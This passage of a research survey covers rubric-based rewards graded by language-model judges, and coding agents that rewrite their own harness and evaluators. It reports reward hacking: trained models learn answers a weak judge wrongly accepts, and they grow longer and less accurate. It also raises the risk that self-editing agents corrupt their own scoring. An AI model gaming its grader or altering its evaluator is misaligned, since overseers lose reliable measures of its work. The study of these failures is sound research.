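| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780, then gives the reduced dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
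| Says that the blood values call for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Does not overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 1.7/5.3, or about 0.32. If a judge sees the calculation but overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion, the reward rises to 0.45.

Mahmoud and colleagues use a more general formula that also allows negative weights for things an answer should not contain. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

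$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Take three criteria with weights 5, 3 and −2, where the last describes a harmful statement. An answer that meets only the first gets

$$\frac{5 + 0 + 2}{10} = 0.7.$$

The 2 is credit for avoiding the harmful statement, so even an empty answer would get 0.2. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

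Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but the single rating no longer shows which criteria earned the reward.

### Gains in medicine and science

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts in each field, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The simplest baseline used the judge's overall rating of each answer instead of a rubric. The best rubric method beat that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA. These are relative gains, so 31% would raise a score of 20 to about 26. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

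A smaller experiment helps to show where the gain comes from. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
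| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the judge's overall rating by about eight points, and adding both raised it by twelve. The model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics only when the model writing them was given a good answer. Human judgment therefore enters mostly through the reference answers, although stronger language models wrote some of those too.

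GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from fitting the model to this grader. The gain on GPQA is smaller but more trustworthy, because multiple-choice questions have known answers.

In a separate comparison, removing all the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the pitfall criteria they write are too vague to penalize much.

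Rubrics can also help when a verifier exists, because a verifier that checks only the final number accepts a solution in which two errors cancel out. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize such faulty steps in mathematics. It also reports that training with verifiable rewards on closed questions and rubric rewards on open ones worked better than either alone.

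### Separating real gains from apparent ones

A rising reward can mean that answers are improving or that the model has found answers the judge wrongly accepts. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge and, separately, with a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

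Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept. The "exploitation rate" is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly accepts ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, start → end | 39 → 65 | 63 → 75 |
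| GPT-OSS-120B, range during training | 15–21 | 19–28 |

The rise in this share matters more than its level, because an imperfect judge will wrongly accept some criteria even if the model has learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share grew during training, which suggests that the model was learning to produce answers that this judge wrongly accepts. The share showed no upward trend with GPT-OSS-120B. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points when GPT-4o-mini judged their medical answers.

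Results on HealthBench were similar. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7% by update 450, while that judge's rewards kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by the kind of mistake:

- **Partly met criteria (36%):** The criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some, as the careless judge did with the bicarbonate dose.
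- **Unstated content (35%):** The judge gave credit for something the answer only implied.
- **Loose matching (29%):** The answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea, but did not make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both.

The panel is an imperfect standard. GPT-OSS-120B matched the marks of medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, and GPT-4o-mini did only four to seven points worse. The researchers also trained only once in each setting, so they could not measure variation between runs.

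### A stopping signal from the model itself

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without the panel. They gave the model the rubric in its prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was absent. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. It closely tracked the panel's scores, and its best value came within 100 updates of the panel's best score in every run. The training judge's reward kept rising until almost the end, so it did not reveal the turning point. Someone still has to write the rubrics, but the method does not require the correct answers that Sick and colleagues needed to choose when to stop self-training.

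The same measurements suggest that a reward is an inefficient way to use a rubric. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Reinforcement learning with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to at most 0.38. The model with the rubric resembles the teachers in SDPO and OPSD, with the rubric as privileged context. Self-distillation might therefore transfer more of that ability than a single reward per answer does, although the trained model would also have the rubric's gaps.

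### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by asking the panel to compare the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

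| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. During training, the share of required content that answers included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of unwanted content they avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in a good answer fairly easily, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead.

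A stronger judge reduced this problem too, but did not eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 rated the answers without a rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

The size of these declines is uncertain. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter accurate one. This standard is sensible, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training produced. No people took part in this comparison. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

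Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, saw similar growth in length when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty kept answers short, and the HealthBench score was 31.4% with the penalty and 29.6% without it. The test cut off long answers, which favours the penalty, but the penalty at least did not lower the score. A length penalty is easy to write because the problem is known in advance, whereas false claims are harder to penalise because the judge has to recognise them.

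### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

Using the most expensive models to mark every answer in a training run can cost a great deal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that expense is necessary, using "verifier" to mean a language-model judge. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with twelve judges, then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the results.

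The table shows some results for Qwen3 8B on the hard HealthBench questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of a judge's accepted criteria that the reference models also accept with the share of the reference models' accepted criteria that the judge also accepts.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference models | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 |
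| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Agreement only roughly predicts how well a judge will work. LFM2 24B had the lowest agreement, and when it judged the smallest trainee, Qwen3 1.7B, the trainee's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03 as its answers shrank to about one token. But Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement, and training with one doubled the model's score while training with the other halved it. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the halving.

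Grading 1,000 tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over the three fields, models trained with Gemma as the judge scored about one point below those trained with the best judge for each test. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so they do not know whether the more expensive judge would have produced better models.

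Plesner and colleagues mostly study different errors from Mahmoud and colleagues, although the title of their paper seems to contradict the other paper. They also used rubrics to score the trained models, so their scores can reveal that a training judge misapplied a rubric, but not that the rubric left something out, because a long answer packed with required facts scores well in both training and testing. They did not test for reward hacking, but they saw a possible sign of it. With every judge, the average length of answers to legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the limit.

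The two studies' findings on judge errors are largely compatible. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, is among the inexpensive judges in Plesner and colleagues', so a cheap judge need not be weak. Even GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, produced about 60% of the HealthBench gain that GPT-OSS-120B did by the end of training. The studies differ more on whether a judge's agreement with top models predicts the training result. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only two judges, too few to settle the question, while Plesner and colleagues compared twelve but did not repeat their runs in a controlled way.

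The kind of error a judge makes may matter more than the number of errors. In earlier work, Plesner and two co-authors reversed the results of coding tests at random and found that error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that errors following a common rule do far more damage than random ones. A judge that regularly accepts half-met criteria makes the more damaging kind of error, which a model can learn to exploit. Two judges with equal agreement could therefore give very different results.

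### Combining several judges

Liu and colleagues found that simply averaging two judges did not help, although an ensemble might be harder to exploit because different judges have different weaknesses. Training with the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a HealthBench score of 30.7%, between the 29.6% and 33.8% from training with each judge alone.

Two changes made the ensemble useful. The first gives more weight to judges whose ratings are more certain. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and its token probabilities give a distribution over those ratings. If the variance of that distribution is $v$, the judge's weight is $1/(1+v)$. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4, and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is $(4 + 0.5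 \times 3)/1.5 \approx 3.67$, slightly above the plain average of 3.5.

The second change removes answers on which the judges strongly disagree by setting their reward to the average of the other answers in the group, which makes their advantage zero. Adding this to the plain average raised the score from 30.7% to 34.7%. The best ensemble reached 36.4%, compared with 33.9% for the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini graded these tests and was also one of the two judges in the confidence-weighted ensembles, which may have inflated their scores. On GPQA, where the score doesn't depend on a judge's judgment, the lead was 0.6 points.

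An ensemble of judges cannot reveal a mistake that they all make, and it does not fill gaps in the rubric. Human judgment still enters through the reference answers on which the rubrics are based.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge

The methods so far use judges as they come. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, introduced Rubric-ARM, which trains both a rubric writer and a judge. Each starts as a copy of Qwen3-8B and first learns from examples of rubrics and judgments. The rest of the training uses prompts with two answers and a label that states which one is better:

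1. The rubric writer stays fixed and writes a rubric for each prompt. GRPO trains the judge to choose the preferred answer, with an extra reward for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed, and GRPO trains the rubric writer. A rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.
3. The two steps repeat on new data.

One test prompt asks whether a thumb war is violent. The word "war" misled two other trained judges. One chose an answer about armed conflict, and the other reached no decision. The trained rubric writer included a firm requirement that the answer say whether a thumb war counts as violence, and the judge then chose correctly.

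On a set of judging tests, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 58.9% for the original Qwen3-8B prompted to do both roles and 70.1% for an earlier system that trained the two roles separately. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues explain that an unreliable judge gives the rubric writer a noisy reward, because the judge can choose wrongly even with a good rubric.

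Rubric-ARM was the better evaluator, and training with it also produced a better model. GRPO with Rubric-ARM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness from 46.8% to 55.4%, while GRPO with a strong competing judge raised it to 52.3%. In another experiment, the model wrote pairs of answers, Rubric-ARM picked the better answer in each pair, and the model was then trained to prefer that answer. The average score rose in each of three rounds.

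Rubric-ARM needs no human-written rubrics, but it uses preference labels from existing datasets to determine which judgments are correct. If those labels are biased towards long or flattering answers, the rubric writer and the judge learn the same bias. The evaluator also stays fixed while it trains the other model, so improvements in that model do not improve the evaluator.

### Self-trained verifiers

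A self-trained verifier would close that loop by learning to judge from labels the model produces itself. Some of the parts already work at small scale. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model of about the same size. It scored 31.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics; neither rubric writer saw reference answers. In another experiment, the small Qwen model judged answers using rubrics from a stronger model. The resulting score was 26.7%, compared with 27.9% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 22.0% when the Qwen model judged without rubrics.

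These experiments replaced one part at a time and left the small model's judging ability unchanged. The Qwen3 8B result is a reason for caution about relying on such a judge, because the trainee was learning from a copy of its original self. But the same judge also failed with the two smaller trainees, so self-judging alone does not explain the collapse. If a judge were trained on its own labels, mistakes in the labels would become mistakes in the judge, a problem also seen in R-Zero. Some systems that rewrite their own harness also let the evaluator change, which makes it harder to tell better work from more generous marking. Telling them apart requires a standard that the system cannot change, such as the experts' marks that Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their panel.

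## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite their harness

Most of the methods covered so far improve a model by changing its weights. An agent can also improve with its weights fixed, by editing the prompts, tools and control code in its harness. Editing the harness is a programming task, so a coding agent that gets better at programming might also get better at making the next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an attempt to exploit this.

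### From proof to experiment

The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proof that a rewrite will help before making it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates that machine to 2003. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model. For example, whether a new tool for running tests helps the agent depends on how the model reacts to it, which can't be derived from the code.

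*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The agent edits its own code, and the new version is scored on programming tasks. The test can't guarantee that a change is an improvement, because a change that raises the score may still make the agent worse at tasks the test doesn't cover.

The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. An archive holds this agent and its working descendants. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, one round goes as follows:

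1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's logs from a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

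The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If $\alpha$ is an agent's score and $n$ its number of working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. People wrote this rule, and the agents cannot change it.

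### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system separately on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, for 80 rounds each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits in both runs and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by the full method and by three restricted versions.

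| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, parent is the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive mattered most because it let the search return to an earlier agent after a bad edit, rather than build everything that followed on that edit. The search could also continue from an edit that lowered the score at first but helped later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

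Self-editing mattered less, since the system still achieved about 60% of the gain on both benchmarks when the starting agent wrote every edit. Using improved agents as editors added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, but the comparison did not hold spending constant. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor.

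Some of the edits also make each task use more compute. The agents learned to view and change individual lines of a file, which probably saves work, but they also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The starting agent might have gained some of the same points by making several attempts, without rewriting anything. The table doesn't include a test of this.

### How much was fitted to the test

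The search chose agents by their scores on the same tasks that produced the headline results, which favours agents that happen to suit those tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The gain was therefore roughly a third smaller on the full benchmark. When o1 proposed improvements to the SWE-bench agents, its input also included that benchmark's private tests, although the researchers reviewed the edits and found no sign of memorized solutions.

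Another problem with SWE-bench, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that its tasks are probably in the training data of many language models. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Memorization is less likely to explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the same Claude model powered both agents. However, better editing tools could also help a model write down a solution it remembers.

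Tests of each agent on the benchmark it did not develop on are more convincing. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score and close to that of the agent that developed on Polyglot. The agent that developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

Transfer to other models was just as uneven. The SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. But the Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by just over one point with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot edits seem mostly to have fixed weaknesses specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues describe all these improvements as general.

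### Small edits with regression tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps almost any working variant and leaves selection to later rounds. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead maintains one harness and accepts an edit only after testing it. The model that runs in the harness also writes the edits, whereas most of the systems compared in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) use a separate coding model to write them.

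Each round of Self-Harness begins by sorting failures into groups with the same cause. Two runs may both time out but need different repairs, because one agent never stopped exploring and the other waited for a download. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. An edit passes if it raises the number of solved tasks on a visible set or a hidden set and lowers it on neither. The model sees records only from the visible set. The system merges every passing edit and starts the next round from the result.

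For example, with the original harness, the model MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 69 of 134 attempts on the visible SWE-bench tasks and 23 of 66 on the hidden ones. An edit that changed these numbers to 70 and 23 would pass, but one that changed them to 75 and 22 would fail, despite the higher total.

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the hidden tasks before and after. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests command-line work, and AppWorld tests work that involves several apps.

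| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

The hidden tasks, which the paper calls "held-out", help decide which edits are kept, so they are not an untouched test. When scores vary from run to run, an edit with no effect can pass the acceptance rule by chance more than a quarter of the time. Chance could therefore explain GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench, which is one extra success in 66 attempts, but not the 37-point gain on AppWorld. The budget and tools for each task stayed the same throughout, so the gains did not come from giving the agents more of either.

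The edits are ordinary. In one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.5 wrote the required script, ran into errors while changing it, deleted it and stopped. The edited harness responds to a tool error with a reminder to create any missing file, and with this change the model rebuilt the script and finished the task. The edited harness for MiniMax interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself. Both starting harnesses were deliberately minimal, so part of the gain comes from adding features that commercial harnesses may already have.

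### Free rewriting without regression tests

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) compares self-written harnesses with commercial ones. The starting harness has 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then reads the full records and rewrites its harness. It may change almost anything, but it can add at most 500 lines in the first round, and this limit falls to 100 by the last. A new version is kept if it runs properly, without any check that it performs better than the old one.

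Unlike the hidden tasks in Self-Harness, the final test tasks did not influence the search. The table shows average percentage scores on these tasks. The commercial harness is OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Code for the GLM models.

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Commercial harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
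| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

The two strongest models gained about five points, matching the performance of harnesses built by professional engineers. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the average of three runs, each of which gained at least 4.5 points. On five benchmarks not used in those rounds, its average rose from 58.5% to 70.9%, but nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness passed along search results that exceeded the model's input limit, and the new one shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

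GPT-5.6 Sol's gains came almost entirely from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. More than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer, so harness edits can do more than prevent crashes and timeouts.

An agent can make itself progressively worse by editing its own harness, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. In the first round, Luna added a feature that deletes old parts of long conversations. This removed information the agent needed, including users' requests, so it kept searching for what it had lost and its runs got longer. Luna treated this as pointless repetition and made the harness delete even more. Over the next three rounds, it cut the retained text from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. A regression test like the one in Self-Harness would probably have rejected at least some of these edits.

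A harness can also lose earlier abilities, which resembles catastrophic forgetting. Xu gave GPT-5.6 Sol two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, with some old tasks mixed in. Its score on tasks with images and video rose by 10.4 points, but its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. Its score on one of them, GAIA2, dropped from 47% to 38% because a new rule made one type of task impossible and the old tasks in the mix included none of that type.

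### Does a better agent become a better editor?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at editing itself. Some of its results support this. About 51% of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every edit. But the share was also 33% when agents edited themselves and the system kept no archive, so self-editing alone did not produce better editors.

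*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) casts more doubt on the assumption, stating that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and all its descendants. If these total $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the agent's "clade metaproductivity" is $S/(S+F)$. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 28 of 80, while another solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 51 of 80. The first agent does better on its own, but its clade metaproductivity is 0.40 and the second's is 0.60, so the search favours the second.

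The assumption makes even less sense outside programming, since an agent that writes better poems has not necessarily learned to edit code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and that step stays the same.

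Hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, even though they weren't designed specifically for programming. They outperformed earlier self-improving systems at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, and the gains carried over to held-out tasks. The meta agents also built themselves useful tools, including persistent memory and a way to track how earlier versions performed.

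The result most relevant to recursive self-improvement is that these meta agents became better at making improvements in a way that was not tied to their original tasks. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics still produced better agents when the task was changed to grading Olympiad mathematics, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent.

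Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which they treat as a long-term motivation. The language models and the evaluation method stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### Updating the weights as well

Editing the harness cannot give a frozen model skills that no prompt or tool can bring out. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates both the harness and the model's weights. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record and either rewrites the harness or trains a LoRA adapter for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that does the tasks. In all three experiments, Claude edited the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

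One experiment used LawBench, where the task is to identify which of 191 criminal charges fits a Chinese court case. Harness edits raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mainly by having the agent build a conventional statistical text classifier. Training the model to write better classification code then raised accuracy to 70.1%, compared with a previous best of 45.0%. In the other experiments, combining harness edits with training produced a GPU program that ran in 1,017 microseconds, down from the previous best of 1,161. On a task that involved removing noise from genetic data, the combination raised the score from 0.240 to 0.289.

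The training rewards on LawBench came from running the model's code on the test cases, so 70.1% is not a held-out score. The comparison with harness edits alone is also uneven, because the combined version ran for more steps after the edits had stalled. SIA uses a fixed model to help improve another, so progress on the tasks does not make the next update better.

### Skills written by people and by models

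A less drastic way to change a harness is to add skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. A growing library of skills would be a simple form of continual learning. If agents could write good skills for themselves, each solved problem could make later ones easier.

So far, models struggle to write useful skills for themselves. SkillsBench is a benchmark of 86 tasks in 11 fields, from healthcare to software engineering. In its first version, human-written skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 points. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Even human-written skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points in a case where the model already did well without them.

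In the current version of *SkillsBench* (2026), one session writes the skills and a fresh agent uses them. Across three combinations of model and harness, human-written skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written ones subtracted 8.1 to 11.5. However, *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes its own skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so *SkillsBench* does not measure whether a library built up over time would help with new tasks.

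Finding the right skill is a separate problem. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran SkillsBench with a collection of 34,000 skills. Agents did substantially worse when they had to decide which skills to load or pick them out from distracting alternatives, even when the human-written skills were available.

Skills that a model revises can work much better than skills it writes once. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. It scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for ordinary self-written ones. The comparison with human-written skills is not quite fair, because the human authors did not get to run the same optimization. Skill∞ led only in software engineering, media and mathematics, three of the eight fields.

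In *SkillOpt-Lite*, Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) show why testing each revision matters. In a pilot study, they gave a coding assistant the records from one batch of tasks and let it edit the skill files once, without checking the result. On two of four benchmarks, the single edit beat a much more elaborate method that ran for four passes through the data. On a spreadsheet benchmark, it left the agent worse than before. Their final method therefore accepts edits only after testing them on separate tasks, and it beat the elaborate method on all six benchmarks. When they let it edit the whole harness and not just the skills, the small model GPT-5.4-nano reached 77.6% on the spreadsheet tasks, slightly above the 76.2% that the much larger GPT-5.5 achieved with a standard harness and optimized skills.

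### Changing the evaluator too

All these systems use a score to decide which edits to keep. An agent that can edit its harness may corrupt its own scoring, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the evaluator where the agent cannot change it. But a fixed evaluator can limit a system's improvement, for example when no benchmark exists for the task or agents have already mastered the existing one.

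The Red Queen Gödel Machine extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by improving both the agent that does the work and a second agent that evaluates it, such as a code reviewer. In each stage of the search, one reviewer stays frozen and grades every agent while rival reviewers develop in parallel. At the end of the stage, the system tests all the reviewers against answers they cannot influence, such as whether real software projects accepted or rejected a piece of code. A rival replaces the current reviewer only if it scores higher. When that happens, the system deletes the old reviewer's grades and keeps the results that did not depend on that reviewer.

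The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each candidate's success rate, the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution. A reviewer that gets 8 of 10 cases right has an estimate of 0.53, while one that gets 70 of 100 right has a higher estimate, 0.62, because a record over more cases is less likely to be luck. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every reviewer's measured score is within $\eta$ of its true score on the test, replacing one with the highest-scoring rival can lower the true score by at most $2\eta$.

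They tested the method on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Astra. They ran the search with the model's reasoning effort set to low. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that each harness then solved at different settings.

| Harness | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness | 68.8 | 76.8 | 83.0 |
| After search with a fixed evaluator | 75.0 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
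| After search with an improving reviewer | 82.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The improving reviewer helped at every setting. After using equal resources, the two searches had found similarly good agents, but the search with a fixed evaluator then stopped improving. Part of the benefit came from shared code, since 83% of the accepted edits changed parts of the program that both the programmer and the reviewer used.

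The table also gives a rare comparison between editing a harness and having the model think for longer. At low effort, the best harness added 13.3 points. Raising the effort from low to high without any edits added 14.2 points. At high effort, the best harness added only 2.7 points, and the one from the fixed-evaluator search was slightly worse than the basic harness. The model therefore seems able to achieve much of the low-effort gain by reasoning more instead, although the edits may be cheaper.

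The method can also work on tasks that have no benchmark of their own, such as writing scientific papers. AI reviewers can train on real acceptance decisions and then guide an agent that writes papers. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of papers from writing agents developed this way, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. An early reviewer was too lenient towards machine-written papers, so the researchers rewarded later reviewers for rejecting papers that earlier ones had accepted. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine authors.

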